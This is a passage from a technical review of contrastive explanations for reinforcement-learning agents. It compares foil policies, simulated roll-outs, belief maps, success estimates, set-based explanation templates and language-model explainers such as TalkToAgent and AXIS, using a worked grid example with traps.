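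The planner can also produce a plan that doesn't answer a question about order. When a user asks why Jerry doesn't deliver the second pallet before the first, the new plan gives the first pallet to Tom, so Jerry never delivers the two pallets in the order the user had in mind. The user can add further constraints to rule this out, but has to notice the problem first.

When the user wants to replace one action at a particular point, the method is closer to forcing an action in reinforcement learning. The planner keeps the original plan up to that point, inserts the user's action and replans the rest. In one example, Tom picks up a pallet instead of preparing a shelf. Both robots are then carrying pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot carrying a pallet can't prepare a shelf, so the goal can't be reached. A learned policy in the same position would keep acting until the simulation ended, without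 establishing that success was impossible.

To use this approach with a learning agent, a developer would need a model that a planner can search, or would have to retrain the agent under the constraint. A planner looks for a good way to meet the user's demand, whereas a simulation of the learned policy shows what the agent itself would do. Their results can differ considerably if the demand takes the agent into states it rarely saw in training.

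The table compares the methods on the grid, assuming that the agent can turn back and that its own route is the best one.

| How the system builds the alternative | What happens on the grid | Expected total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one step to the right, then follow the learned policy | One step right and back, then the Up route: 14 steps | 7.10 | What would this one step cost? |
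| Force the user's rule for the whole route | Eight steps, with a 14% chance of ending in a trap | 4.94 | What if you did exactly what I said? |
| Repaired bonus with σ = 8, ε = 0.1, γ′ = 0 | Three steps right and back, then the Up route: 18 steps | 6.70 | What if you followed my suggestion for the first few tiles? |
| Plan again, with Right as the required first step | One step right and back, then the Up route: 14 steps | 7.10 | What is the best you could do while meeting my demand? |

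### Alternatives that name a result

Some users care about a result rather than a particular action. They may want to know how the agent would have to behave to have fewer collisions. Kim and colleagues leave such requests to future work, but *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) describes a method that adjusts the learned policy until it reaches a target return, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It has a similar purpose to σ in the 2018 construction, but it limits how much the policy changes rather than where it changes.

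*BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the target return with a target level of some behaviour. In its example, reducing a car's collision score from 0.7 to 0.1 means making "slower" more likely and "faster" less likely when another vehicle is close ahead. The search may find any of several equally small changes, depending on where it starts, so two runs can give different foils. A user who asked "why not go right?" would get little help, because many policies with the same return never go right.

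Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), whose work Saulières describes, take the actions that the user expected in certain states and look for changes to the task that would lead the agent to choose them. One possible change is to assume that each action always has its most likely outcome. On the grid, this would remove the slipping and raise the Right route to 9.20, so the agent would choose it. The user could then conclude that the agent avoids the route because of the risk of slipping. This method finds the reason without simulating a foil policy, but it is closer to a counterfactual state than to a comparison of consequences.

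### When the user names no alternative

If the user asks only "Why did you go Up?", the system has to choose the foil itself. Amitai and colleagues use the agent's second-best action by default. They assume that it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. This foil shows what the agent nearly did instead, which is useful when the agent faces a close decision between two distinct options. But the second-best action may be one that no user would think of. Suppose the agent on the grid can also push against the wall on its left, which leaves it in place with a penalty of 0.1. That action is worth 7.20 and Right is worth 7.10, so the system would compare Up with pushing against the wall instead of with Right.

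The default has a similar weakness when actions are continuous. A pump's voltage can be set anywhere in a range, so a voltage almost identical to the best one will have almost the same value. The user would learn very little from comparing them. Developers would have to require a minimum difference between the fact and the foil, or choose the foil another way, such as by the trade-off between the agent's objectives.

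Amitai and colleagues mention the worst action as another option but leave it for future study. Comparing the agent's choice with the worst action shows the user what is at stake. When the agent is next to a trap, for example, the worst action is to step into it, and the comparison makes the danger obvious. But almost any choice looks good beside the worst one, so a user who doubts whether the agent picked the better of two reasonable routes learns nothing from hearing that it avoided the worst move.

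*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) suggests a way to avoid picking a single foil for agents that a programmer has given explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When the user leaves the foil unstated, the system finds every valid alternative and combines the reasons for rejecting each one. Alternatives are valid only if they belong to the same decision, which excludes irrelevant actions. The combined answer should include the reason the user wanted, as long as their foil is among the alternatives, but it also includes reasons for rejecting options they never considered. This may be acceptable with four actions, but with many possible routes the answer would lose most of the brevity that makes contrastive explanations useful.

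When the user chooses the foil, the explanation answers the question they asked, and Amitai and colleagues' method can accept such a foil. The user must be able to enter it in a form that matches their question. For example, a user who is thinking of the whole route along the wall needs a way to enter a route, not just a list of single actions to pick from.

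## Simulating what follows from each course of action

Once the system has one policy for the fact and another for the foil, it can run both and record what happens. Each run is called a roll-out. It needs a start state, a policy, a transition model and a horizon, which is the number of steps to simulate. At every step the policy picks an action, the transition model supplies the next state, and the system stores the pair. The output is a list:

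path(s₀, π) = (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ)

Both roll-outs start from the state the user asked about, so any difference between the lists comes from the policies or from chance. On the grid, the list for Up is always the same, but the list for Right varies because the agent may slip into a trap.

### One path or many

Van der Waa and colleagues describe two ways to deal with chance. The system can follow the most likely transition at each step, which gives a single path, or it can build a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each state at each step. They build their explanations from the single path.

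In the running example, simulating only the most likely transitions hides the agent's main reason for choosing Up, which is the risk of a trap on the Right route. Each of the last three steps to the right is safe 95% of the time, so the simulated path never ends in a trap, although 14.3% of runs along that route do. The simulated path for Right reaches the goal in 8 steps with a total reward of 9.2, against 7.30 for Up. A user comparing the two paths would see that Right is quicker, avoids the forest and earns more, and would find no reason to prefer Up.

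The single path would show no traps even if 14 steps were slippery instead of three, although more than half of all runs would then end in one. An event appears on this path only if it is the most likely outcome of some step, and the dangers that a careful agent avoids are often unlikely at every step.

Following the most likely transition at each step may not even find the most probable path. Suppose the first step leads to an open field 60% of the time and to a corridor 40% of the time, and the field then branches into ten equally likely paths while the corridor has only one. Following the most likely transition leads into the field, where each path has a probability of 6%, and misses the corridor path, which has a probability of 40%.

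A distribution over paths avoids these problems. On a small grid the system can calculate it exactly, and elsewhere it can estimate it by repeating the roll-out and counting how often each path occurs. With five runs of the Right route, there is a 46% chance that none would hit a trap, and with 20 runs the chance is about 5%. With 200 runs, the estimated risk would typically be within 2.5 percentage points of the true 14.3%. But the user has to take in a set of frequencies instead of a single path.

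### How far to look ahead

A horizon that is too short can also hide the reason for a choice. With a horizon of five steps, the Right roll-out stops just before the first slippery tile, so repeating it will never show a trap. With a horizon of eight, Right usually reaches the goal while Up is still four steps short, so a system that listed both outcomes would report that only Right reaches the goal.

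If the task ends, the system can run both policies to the end. Otherwise, it can add the agent's value for the last simulated state as an estimate of the rewards still to come. But that value assumes that the agent follows its learned policy from then on, so if the user meant the foil to continue, the estimate describes a different course of action.

### Where the transitions come from

The most reliable way to predict what follows from each course of action is to run a simulator that can start from any state. Most agents in research learn inside such a simulator. When none exists, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a separate model alongside the agent to predict transitions.

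Small errors in a learned model can reverse the comparison. Suppose the learned chance of slipping is 2% per step instead of the true 5%. The predicted risk on the Right route falls from 14.3% to 5.9%, and its expected total rises from 4.94 to 7.44, just above the 7.30 for Up. The explanation would then wrongly show the agent choosing the worse route.

Errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model predicts the wrong tile once in 50 steps, about 22% of its 12-step paths contain at least one error, and the rest of each such path continues from the wrong place. Predictions for the foil are likely to be less accurate than those for the fact, because a trained agent mostly visits states on its preferred routes. A model that learns from the agent's experience therefore has the least data about the routes the agent avoids, which are the ones users ask about.

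Some methods store predictions while the agent trains instead of simulating when a user asks a question. They answer quickly and need no transition model, but they can only answer questions about courses of action for which they have stored predictions.

### Branching from a saved state

COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), the method of Amitai and colleagues, uses a simulator that can reload an earlier state. They applied it to an agent that drives a car on a multi-lane highway and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. While the trained agent drives, the program repeats these steps at every state:

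1. Save the state.
2. Force the alternative action, by default the agent's second choice.
3. Let the learned policy drive until k new states have passed, and store them.
4. Reload the saved state and carry on with the agent's preferred action.

The drive already contains the states that followed the preferred action, and these form the other half of each comparison. In the video, a red rectangle starts around the agent's car and moves away from it as the two courses diverge. Amitai and colleagues used k = 7 steps and ran 200 simulations of each agent. They chose k to suit the highway, because the difference has no time to appear with too few steps, and later states influence the outcome more than the action in question with too many.

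Each alternative is simulated only once. If the other drivers behave randomly, two videos may differ because of what those drivers did, and a viewer cannot tell whether this happened. Repeating step 3 would show how much of the difference was due to chance, but viewers would have more videos to watch.

The program can also choose which comparisons to show a user who hasn't asked about a particular moment. It ranks states by the difference in value between the two end states:

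importance = |V(end of fact) − V(end of foil)|

V is the return the agent expects from a state onwards. The summary contains the four highest-ranked pairs, and any two may share at most five states. Amitai and colleagues also tried ranking states by the difference between the action values at the start. This ranking selected moments when the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original course, so the two videos were almost identical.

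The measure suits the highway, which has no destination and where only a crash ends a run early, but it would work badly on the grid. By the usual definition, a state that ends the task has a value of zero because no reward can follow it. An alternative that reached the goal would therefore get the same score as one that fell into a trap. The formula also leaves out rewards collected on the way, which on the grid include the 20-point penalty. Adding the rewards from each run to the value of its last state would fix both problems.

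### Counting successes during training

Some users only want to know whether the agent will succeed. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a memory of its own training for this purpose. The agent counts how often it takes each action in each state, and how many of those occasions belong to an attempt that reached the goal. Its estimated probability of success is the ratio of the two:

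P(s, a) = successful transitions / all transitions

*Explainable Robotic Systems* (2023), a set of slides on this work, gives figures for one state in a grid. Going down has an action value of −0.181 and a 73.6% probability of success, going right has −0.411 and 65.6%, and going left has −0.998 and zero. If a user asks why it didn't go left, the agent can answer that going left has no chance of success, while going down has a 73.6% chance.

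Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a building of six rooms. Two symmetrical routes lead to the goal, and the rooms along them have exits that end the attempt in failure. After 50 attempts, the chance of success estimated from memory was 70% for going right from the first room and 48% for going left. In a second experiment, where moves sometimes went wrong, the figures were 51% for right and 69% for left. The building was the same in both experiments, but the robots had explored different sides first, and the percentages reflected that experience rather than a difference between the routes.

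These figures are hard to interpret because the counts combine attempts from every stage of training. Suppose an agent tried an action 60 times early in training and succeeded 30% of the time, then tried it 40 times near the end and succeeded 90% of the time. The memory gives a success rate of 54%, which isn't accurate for either stage.

After training, different actions can have similar probabilities of success. After 300 attempts, this was true of the robot's three options in the first room, even though one was to stay where it was, because a robot that waits for one step can still leave by either door. Similarly, a trained agent on the grid that steps right can turn back and still reach the goal every time. Up and Right would both have a success rate of 100%, so comparing them would give no reason to prefer either.

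Cruz and colleagues also wanted to save memory. They say that the memory needed grows with the number of states, actions and attempts and with the length of each attempt. (The algorithm as printed empties its list at the start of every attempt, so it seems to need much less than that.) Their first alternative replaces the counts with a second table, which the agent learns in parallel with its action values:

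P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here φ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. This is the usual value update with success in place of reward and no discounting. The table takes as much memory as the action values. Each update moves the estimate towards recent experience, so the influence of early attempts fades.

The second alternative needs no extra memory. If the only reward R comes at the goal and the agent always gets there, the action value is roughly R multiplied by γ once for each step, so the number of steps n can be recovered from the value:

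n ≈ log(Q/R) / log γ

This gives a usable answer to "how long will it take?" Cruz and colleagues then convert the same quantity into a probability of success:

P ≈ (1 − σ) × [½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1]

They limit the result to between 0 and 1. Here σ is the chance that a move goes wrong, whereas van der Waa and colleagues use σ for the distance setting in their foil construction. In the six-room building, the formula matched the memory closely, with a mean squared error below 0.01 for every action.

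The match doesn't show that the formula measures success, because with σ the same for every action, the formula depends only on the action value, which falls with distance as well as with risk. Suppose the grid had a single reward of 1 at the goal and γ were 0.9. Up would have a value of 0.314 and Right, with its traps, 0.410. With σ at 0, the formula gives a 75% chance of success for Up and 81% for Right, but the true probabilities are 100% and 86%. The safe route gets a lower "probability of success" only because it is longer, so a user who relied on the answer would choose the dangerous one.

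Cruz and colleagues also applied the formula to a robot arm that learns to sort six objects from 64 × 64 pixel camera images. The arm could reply that grabbing an object gave it a 59% chance of sorting everything, compared with 38% for moving left. They considered the memory method unfeasible on this task, so these percentages are unconfirmed. Given how the formula behaves on the grid, the percentages are better treated as rescaled action values than as forecasts.

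### Maps of the states an agent expects

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, store much more than a chance of success. For each action in each state, their agent learns a belief map H, which records how often it expects to visit every other state and take each action there, with later visits discounted by γ. Whenever Q-learning updates an action value, the program updates the map in the same way:

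H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The action a* is the one with the highest value in the next state. The rule has the same form as the Q-learning update, with 1(s, a), which marks a visit, in place of the reward.

This similarity guarantees that multiplying each entry in the map by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, gives the action value. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction. All maps and values start at zero, so the equality holds at the start. If it holds before an update, it holds afterwards, because multiplying the map's update by the rewards produces the Q-learning update exactly. The expected visits therefore fully account for the agent's preference, even partway through training.

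On the grid, the map for Up has a 1 for each of the 12 steps. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 7.30, the action value of Up. The map for Right has the same 12 entries plus two more, for stepping right and stepping back, and gives 7.10. To explain the choice, the system subtracts one map from the other. The shared route cancels out, which leaves the two wasted steps that each lower the total by 0.1.

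The result is accurate, but the traps are missing again because each map assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the first action. To include the traps, the system would have to learn another map for the foil policy. That map would show an expected 0.143 visits to a trap, which would lower the route's total by 2.85 at 20 points per visit. The rewards would first need some rearranging, since the proof requires them to depend only on the state and action, not on whether the agent slips. Yau and colleagues had the same problem in the card game blackjack and solved it by adding separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

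They argue that predictions of this kind have to be stored during training, because nobody can recover them from the action values afterwards. Their proof uses a small task in which two different routes each earn a total of 2, so you can't tell from that value which route the agent expects to take. The proof doesn't rule out recovering the predictions with a roll-out, which also uses the policy and a transition model.

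Belief maps show what the agent expected even when it was mistaken, which is the stronger argument for them. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. It learned to overestimate the risk of going bust when it took another card, so it stopped early. A simulation with the real rules would show the true risk, which doesn't explain the agent's caution, whereas the belief map shows the exaggerated risk that it acted on. The belief map is more useful to a developer looking for a fault, but someone who wants to know what will happen needs the simulation.

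The maps are harder to read than a path because they add up visits over time, which loses the order of events. In a taxi task, where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, the outward and return journeys overlap until the agent is well into its trip. When γ is below 1, the maps also discount later visits, so their entries aren't probabilities. At γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of entering a trap five steps from now appears as about 3%.

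The guarantee also fails for neural networks, since they start from random numbers instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from networks, but warn that such a map could show an intention that the agent doesn't have.

### Best and worst cases

A user who wants more than one path but less than a full distribution could look at a few selected paths. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, show the best, worst and most probable scenarios that may follow from a state. They prove that finding these scenarios exactly is W[1]-hard, so computer scientists expect the running time of any exact algorithm to rise steeply as the scenarios get longer.

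Saulières and colleagues' approximation treats the environment as a second agent. A hostile environment learns to choose the worst outcomes for the original agent, and a favourable one learns to choose the best. Both are trained by the same method as the original agent, and both see its action before choosing what happens next. Once they are trained, producing a scenario takes only one pass through its steps. For the most probable scenario, they take the most likely transition at each step, as van der Waa and colleagues do.

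Saulières and colleagues tested the approximation on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. They scored each worst-case scenario by the fraction of 10,000 random scenarios from the same state that were no worse. On a 4 × 4 lake, this score and its best-case equivalent were perfect from all seven states they tried. On an 8 × 8 lake, both averaged about 0.83 over 20 states, with the failures mostly in an area the agent had rarely explored. On a third map, where a good policy could avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing because it never made the agent fall, which they reasonably take as evidence that the policy was good.

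The method explains only the agent's own policy, but a developer could extend it by training a hostile environment against the foil policy too. On the grid, the worst case for Up would still be a safe arrival with 7.30, while the worst case for Right would be a trap. This comparison would include the reason that the most probable path leaves out. But it wouldn't show how likely the trap is, because a risk of one in a million would produce the same scenario as a risk of one in seven.

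The definitions of Saulières and colleagues can exclude far-fetched events by ignoring any transition less than α times as probable as the most likely one. The choice of α therefore determines which dangers the user hears about. On the grid, a slip is only 0.053 times as probable as a safe step, so any α above 0.053 would again leave the traps out of the explanation.

### Cost and scale

The number of roll-out steps needed to answer a single question is the number of runs multiplied by the horizon, added up over the two policies. A thousand runs of both routes on the grid take about 20,000 simulated steps, which is trivial there but may be slow in a detailed physics simulator. COViz runs its simulations in advance, with k extra steps for every state the agent visits. If each of the 200 drives lasted 80 steps, the limit in training, that would be 112,000 extra steps per agent.

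Belief maps need little extra computation but a lot of memory. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, which gives 3,000 action values, while a complete set of maps has 9 million entries. Hostile and favourable environments each need their own training, and because they learn to respond to one policy, every new foil would require more training. In *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates*, Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr report a similar limit for a method that looks back over an agent's history for its most important actions. When the history is long, the program has to approximate, which reduces quality.

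The environments in these studies are small:

| Method | Largest tests | What the method predicted there |
|---|---|---|
| COViz (Amitai and colleagues) | Highway driving, with 25 numbers describing each state and five actions | The next seven states |
| Success probabilities (Cruz and colleagues) | Six rooms for the memory; sorting from 64 × 64 images for the formula | One percentage per action |
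| Belief maps (Yau and colleagues) | A taxi task with 500 states | Expected visits to every state |
| Scenarios (Saulières and colleagues) | An 8 × 8 lake; four drones on a windy 10 × 10 grid | Five or six steps |

Roll-outs should be the easiest method to extend to larger tasks, since they need only a working simulator and a policy. But people may struggle to follow the output, because a state in a large task may be an image or hundreds of numbers. Belief maps are both hard to extend to such tasks and hard to follow, and Yau and colleagues say their method is best suited to tasks with few dimensions that are easy to draw. They suggest recording expected visits to concepts that people already use instead of to individual states. A chess program could then explain a move as leading to a pinned knight.

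## From simulated states to an answer in words

A roll-out of the Up route is a list of 12 grid positions, each with a move. Because such a list wouldn't work as a reason for most people, Van der Waa and colleagues translate the simulated states and actions into things a person would recognise, such as a forest or a trap, before comparing the two routes.

### Two translations

The method uses two functions. The first, k, turns a state into concepts that are true or false of it, using one yes-or-no classifier for each concept. In the grid example, the classifiers detect whether the agent is in the forest, or next to a forest, a wall, a trap or the monster. The second function, t, takes these concepts and an action and gives the probability of each outcome concept. The outcomes in the grid are reaching the goal, falling into a trap, ending up next to the monster and entering the forest. Neither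 function affects the agent, which learns from the original states and rewards. The system can train the classifiers while the agent explores.

The developer can also label each outcome as good or bad. These labels let the system present good and bad outcomes differently in the final sentence, but don't affect the simulation or the comparison.

Because t works from concepts, the concepts must include everything that decides what happens next. "Next to a trap" isn't enough, since a step to the right may lead into the trap or away from it. No concept on the list mentions the goal, so t would also struggle to predict when the agent reaches it. Van der Waa and colleagues avoid both problems, perhaps by accident, when they define the translated path:

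Path(s₀, π) = (c₀, o₀), (c₁, o₁), …, (cₙ, oₙ)

Each c lists the concepts true of a simulated state, and each o is the outcome of the action taken there. In this definition, t takes the state itself as input, which contradicts the earlier definition but works better.

The definition also leaves open how to turn the probabilities from t into the definite outcomes that the path needs. On the sixth step of the Right route, t should give a trap a probability of 5%. The trap disappears if the system keeps only the most likely outcome of each step, but it appears if the system keeps every possible outcome, even though the agent never slips on the simulated path. Van der Waa and colleagues don't say which they intend, so the worked example below keeps the most likely outcome, in line with their choice of the most probable path.

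### Who supplies the vocabulary

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest using the outcomes the developer had in mind when designing the reward function. This is a sensible start, because the agent learned to seek or avoid those outcomes. But Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, object that developers and users may not share a vocabulary, and doubt that every action has outcomes that someone can label good or bad. The forest, for example, counts as bad because the designer set a penalty of half a point per tile, but a user who thinks of it as cover from the monster would call it good.

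Sreedharan and colleagues asked users for the concepts instead. Graduate students played two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target, and then described the concepts they thought mattered. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for the other. The researchers still had to write a script for each concept to find example states. They then trained image classifiers for 18 concepts in the first version and 32 in the second, which were right more than 99% of the time on average.

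### Subtracting one set of consequences from the other

Van der Waa and colleagues compare the translated paths as sets. The relative complement, fact \ foil, contains the consequences that occur under the fact but not the foil. For a more extensive explanation, they recommend the symmetric difference, fact △ foil, which also includes the consequences that occur only under the foil.

Taken literally, the members of these sets are pairs of concepts and outcomes. The agent reaches the goal from beside a trap on one route and from open ground on the other, so the two arrivals would count as different consequences and wouldn't cancel. The example here avoids this by listing concepts and outcomes separately, as the sentence templates do.

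A template is a sentence with gaps for the system to fill. The main one starts "For the next n actions I will mostly perform a", where a is the most common action on the path. It then lists the situations the agent will meet, the good outcomes and, after "but also", the bad ones. Another template ends with the outcomes that the agent's actions prevent. Its formula takes these from the agent's own path, so the agent would claim to prevent outcomes it is about to bring about. They should come from foil \ fact. Van der Waa and colleagues give no template for a contrast and say only that the system can build one in a similar way.

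On the grid, the outcomes of the Up route are {forest, goal}. The most probable path for Right has only {goal}. Reaching the goal cancels, which leaves {forest} as the relative complement, and the symmetric difference is the same because Right has no outcome of its own. If Up is the most common action on its route, the filled template is roughly:

"For the next 12 actions I will mostly go Up. This will take me through the forest."

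The user asked why the agent prefers Up and was told a drawback of Up. The sentence is true, and the system followed its procedure. The state concepts help a little, since the symmetric difference would also include being next to a trap, which happens only on the Right route. But the user would still have to guess that the agent might fall into the trap.

The result changes if the simulation of Right includes a slip:

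| How the system simulates Right | Outcomes under Right | Only under Up (relative complement) | Under exactly one route (symmetric difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable path | goal | forest | forest |
| One random run that ends in a trap | trap | forest, goal | forest, goal, trap |
| Many runs, with their outcomes pooled | goal, trap | forest | forest, trap |

Pooling many runs gives the most accurate estimate of what happens after going Right, but the relative complement still contains only the forest. It lists only what happens under the fact, so it can never include a harm that the agent avoids. Avoided harms are often the main reasons for a cautious agent's choice. The system therefore needs the symmetric difference, with each outcome labeled by route. It could then answer, "Going Up takes me through the forest, but going Right takes me into a trap."

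That answer finally contains the agent's reason, but it overstates the risk. A user would think that Right always ends in a trap, when it does so about 14% of the time. A set records only whether something happened, so the answer would be the same if the risk were one in a million. It would also be the same if Up crossed 30 forest tiles instead of three. If Right crossed even one, the forest would drop out of the contrast. Sets don't record order either, so a taxi that refuels before collecting its passenger has the same outcomes as one that refuels afterwards. They also don't record the size of a penalty, so half a point for a forest tile and 20 points for a trap are both "bad".

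More simulation can even make the contrast worse, because with enough runs, any outcome that is possible under both policies disappears from the answer. Suppose Up carried a 0.1% risk of a trap. In 1,000 runs of Up, there is a 63% chance that at least one ends in a trap. The trap would then disappear from the answer, even though the risk on the Right route is 143 times as high.

### Wrong and missing concepts

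A classifier error can have the same effect. Suppose the trap detector gives a false alarm on one safe tile in 200. The 12-step Up route then has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm. If that happens, a trap appears under both policies, and the symmetric difference shrinks to the forest again. Repeating the run doesn't help, because the classifier makes the same mistake on the same tile each time. If the detector instead misses the real traps, Right looks safe.

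A missing concept is harder to notice. If nobody had defined "trap", the explanation would include only the forest, and nothing in it would show the user that something was missing.

The method of Sreedharan and colleagues explains why a user's plan fails or costs more, in tasks without chance events. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, a user might ask why the character jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The system looks for a condition that walking left requires but the current state doesn't meet. It starts with every concept absent from that state, samples nearby states, and rejects a concept if the action works without it. The remaining concept is "no skull on the left". If no concept remains, the system signals that its vocabulary is incomplete.

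This search is also vulnerable to classifier errors. If the classifier misses a concept just once in a state where the action works, the search rejects that concept. With the less accurate classifiers, this sometimes eliminated the correct answer. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore gave each concept a probability that rises or falls with every sample, and rejected a concept only if its probability fell below 1%. The revised search found the right explanation in every test, though in one case its confidence was only 51% because the concept was so common that finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence.

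The answer gives the condition that the user's plan violated. This helps when the plan is impossible, but on the grid both routes are possible and the user needs to know how their consequences compare.

### Reporting probabilities instead of sets

The smallest repair is to report each outcome with its probability under both policies. This proposal is this reference's own. The system runs each policy many times and records the share of runs in which the outcome occurs at least once. The contrast is the difference between the two shares:

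D(o) = P(o | fact) − P(o | foil)

| Outcome | Up | Right | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 100% | 85.7% | +14.3 points |
| Falls into a trap | 0% | 14.3% | −14.3 points |
| Enters the forest | 100% | 0% | +100 points |

From this table, a template could produce: "If I go Up, I will certainly reach the goal, but I have to cross the forest. If I go Right, I avoid the forest but have a 14% chance of falling into a trap." Reaching the goal now stays in the contrast because the two routes differ in how reliably they get there. A 0.1% risk of a trap on the Up route would hardly change this answer, whereas using the set difference amounts to rounding every nonzero probability up to 100%.

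The system can leave out outcomes with a very small D to keep the answer short. The cut-off should depend on the outcome, because a difference of one percentage point matters little for a forest but a great deal for a fatal accident.

The repair doesn't correct classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly detected a trap on a tile that Up always crosses, the table would show a 100% chance of a trap for Up. A developer could at least spot the contradiction, since a trap ends the run and the table also shows a 100% chance of reaching the goal for Up. The table still omits the number of forest tiles, which the system could add as an average per run. It also omits how much each outcome matters to the agent, which depends on the rewards.

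It also omits timing. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, go further and predict the probability of each event at each future step. They criticise the 2018 method for relying on the single most likely path and for needing a model of the environment. Their own method learns from experience. For each event, it estimates Q_h, the expected discounted number of occurrences up to step h, for every h up to a limit. Subtracting neighbouring estimates isolates one step:

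P(event at step h) = (Q_h − Q_(h−1)) / γʰ

Here h starts at 0 for the first action. If the agent followed the whole Right route, the probability of a trap would be zero for the first five steps, then 5%, 4.75% and 4.51%.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and gets held up by traffic on 10% of its moves. In one state, the taxi's policy prefers to go south. The taxi will then most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it refuels first but still has a considerable risk of running out. Comparing the sets of possible events would show refuelling as the only difference, because the pickup, the drop-off and the empty tank are possible either way. The step-by-step probabilities show that going south completes the job much sooner.

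The predictions were accurate on average. Their mean squared errors against exact values were below 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of at most two or three percentage points. But the biggest error averaged 12 to 28 points for actions the policy chose and 21 to 78 points for other actions, depending on the event. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, which seems fair for most states, but a user asking about a foil could occasionally get a badly wrong answer without any warning.

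Like the belief maps of Yau and colleagues, these predictions assume that the agent follows its learned policy after the first action. A developer would have to train a separate set of predictions for the user's whole route, or the traps would be missing again.

### Language models as interpreters

Templates produce stiff sentences, and a person has to convert the user's question into a form the system can simulate. Language models can write more natural sentences and convert the question. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues used a language model to explain an agent's behavior from a record of its states and actions, and let users ask counterfactual questions. They reported "minimal hallucination", meaning the model made few statements without a basis in the record. But a record of what the agent did can't confirm what would have happened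 if it had acted differently. Systems from 2025 connect the language model to a simulator.

One of these is TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues tested by asking it about a trained agent that controls the water levels in four tanks. A language model called the coordinator reads the question, picks an explanation tool and fills in its settings, such as which pump to change, to what voltage and for how long. The user's foil becomes a fixed action, a smoothing factor or a new policy in code, which the simulator runs. Another model, the explainer, receives the resulting plots with a description of the tanks and writes a short answer.

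To test the coordinator, Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions of five types and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5% of the time when the prompt included a few labelled examples, and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 also extracted the right settings every time. Real users may phrase their questions less clearly than the researchers did, so these figures are probably optimistic.

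Kim and colleagues did not test the wording of the answers in a comparable way. They judged some examples themselves and found them accurate, but one printed answer disagrees with their own account. In that example, the user asks why the agent doesn't do the opposite for 200 seconds, to prevent the level in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way (an inverse response). According to Kim and colleagues, the opposite control immediately reduced this effect, but made it worse in tank 2 and harmed control overall. In the language model's answer, opposite control "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilises both tanks. The agent's choice is better in both accounts, but the model's answer omits the immediate improvement the user wanted.

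TalkToAgent needs no trained classifiers for the consequences it describes. The explainer model labels the curves itself, for example as an overshoot. This saves the developer from defining a vocabulary, but it also means that nobody has measured how often the labels are correct.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that gives the language model more freedom. The model chooses which alternatives to simulate. It can simulate a car taking a different action, remove or add a car, or look up what a car was doing at a given time. After each simulation, it drafts an explanation and decides whether it has enough information to stop, up to a limit of ten rounds. It then writes a final answer from everything it has collected.

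In one scenario, a user asked why a car had moved to the left lane, and a model tested two alternatives. In the first, the car stayed in its lane and had to slow down sharply for another car that was merging. In the second, the other car didn't merge, and the first car drove on smoothly without changing lanes. The first test compares consequences and the second changes the situation to find out what prompted the decision, so together they make a stronger case than either alone.

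| Step | TalkToAgent | AXIS |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the foil | The user describes it, and a language model converts it into settings or code | A language model chooses which alternatives to test |
| Predict what follows | Simulator | Simulator |
| Translate the result | A language model reads the plots | A program turns positions, named manoeuvres and rewards into text |
| Word the answer | Language model | Language model |

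AXIS keeps an explicit translation step, in which a program uses hand-written conditions to match each car's steering and acceleration to manoeuvres such as "change lanes". Gyevnár and colleagues compared how useful different kinds of input were in three scenarios, and found that these named manoeuvres consistently helped both models they examined.

The evaluation of AXIS covered ten driving scenarios and five language models. Another language model scored each explanation for correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. Every model scored 0.23 to 0.64 points higher with AXIS than with a description of the scene and no simulator. The evaluator also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action from four options. Goal predictions improved for four of the models and stayed the same for the fifth. Action predictions improved for two and got worse for three.

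The gains in correctness are less certain than they look. The smallest is within the margin of error. A bigger problem is that AXIS produced an explanation in every round, about five on average. Gyevnár and colleagues reported the one with the best combined score for correctness and preference, while the models without a simulator had no such choice. Choosing the best of several attempts raises the score even if the simulations add nothing, and a system in normal use couldn't choose this way because it has no expert answer to compare its drafts with.

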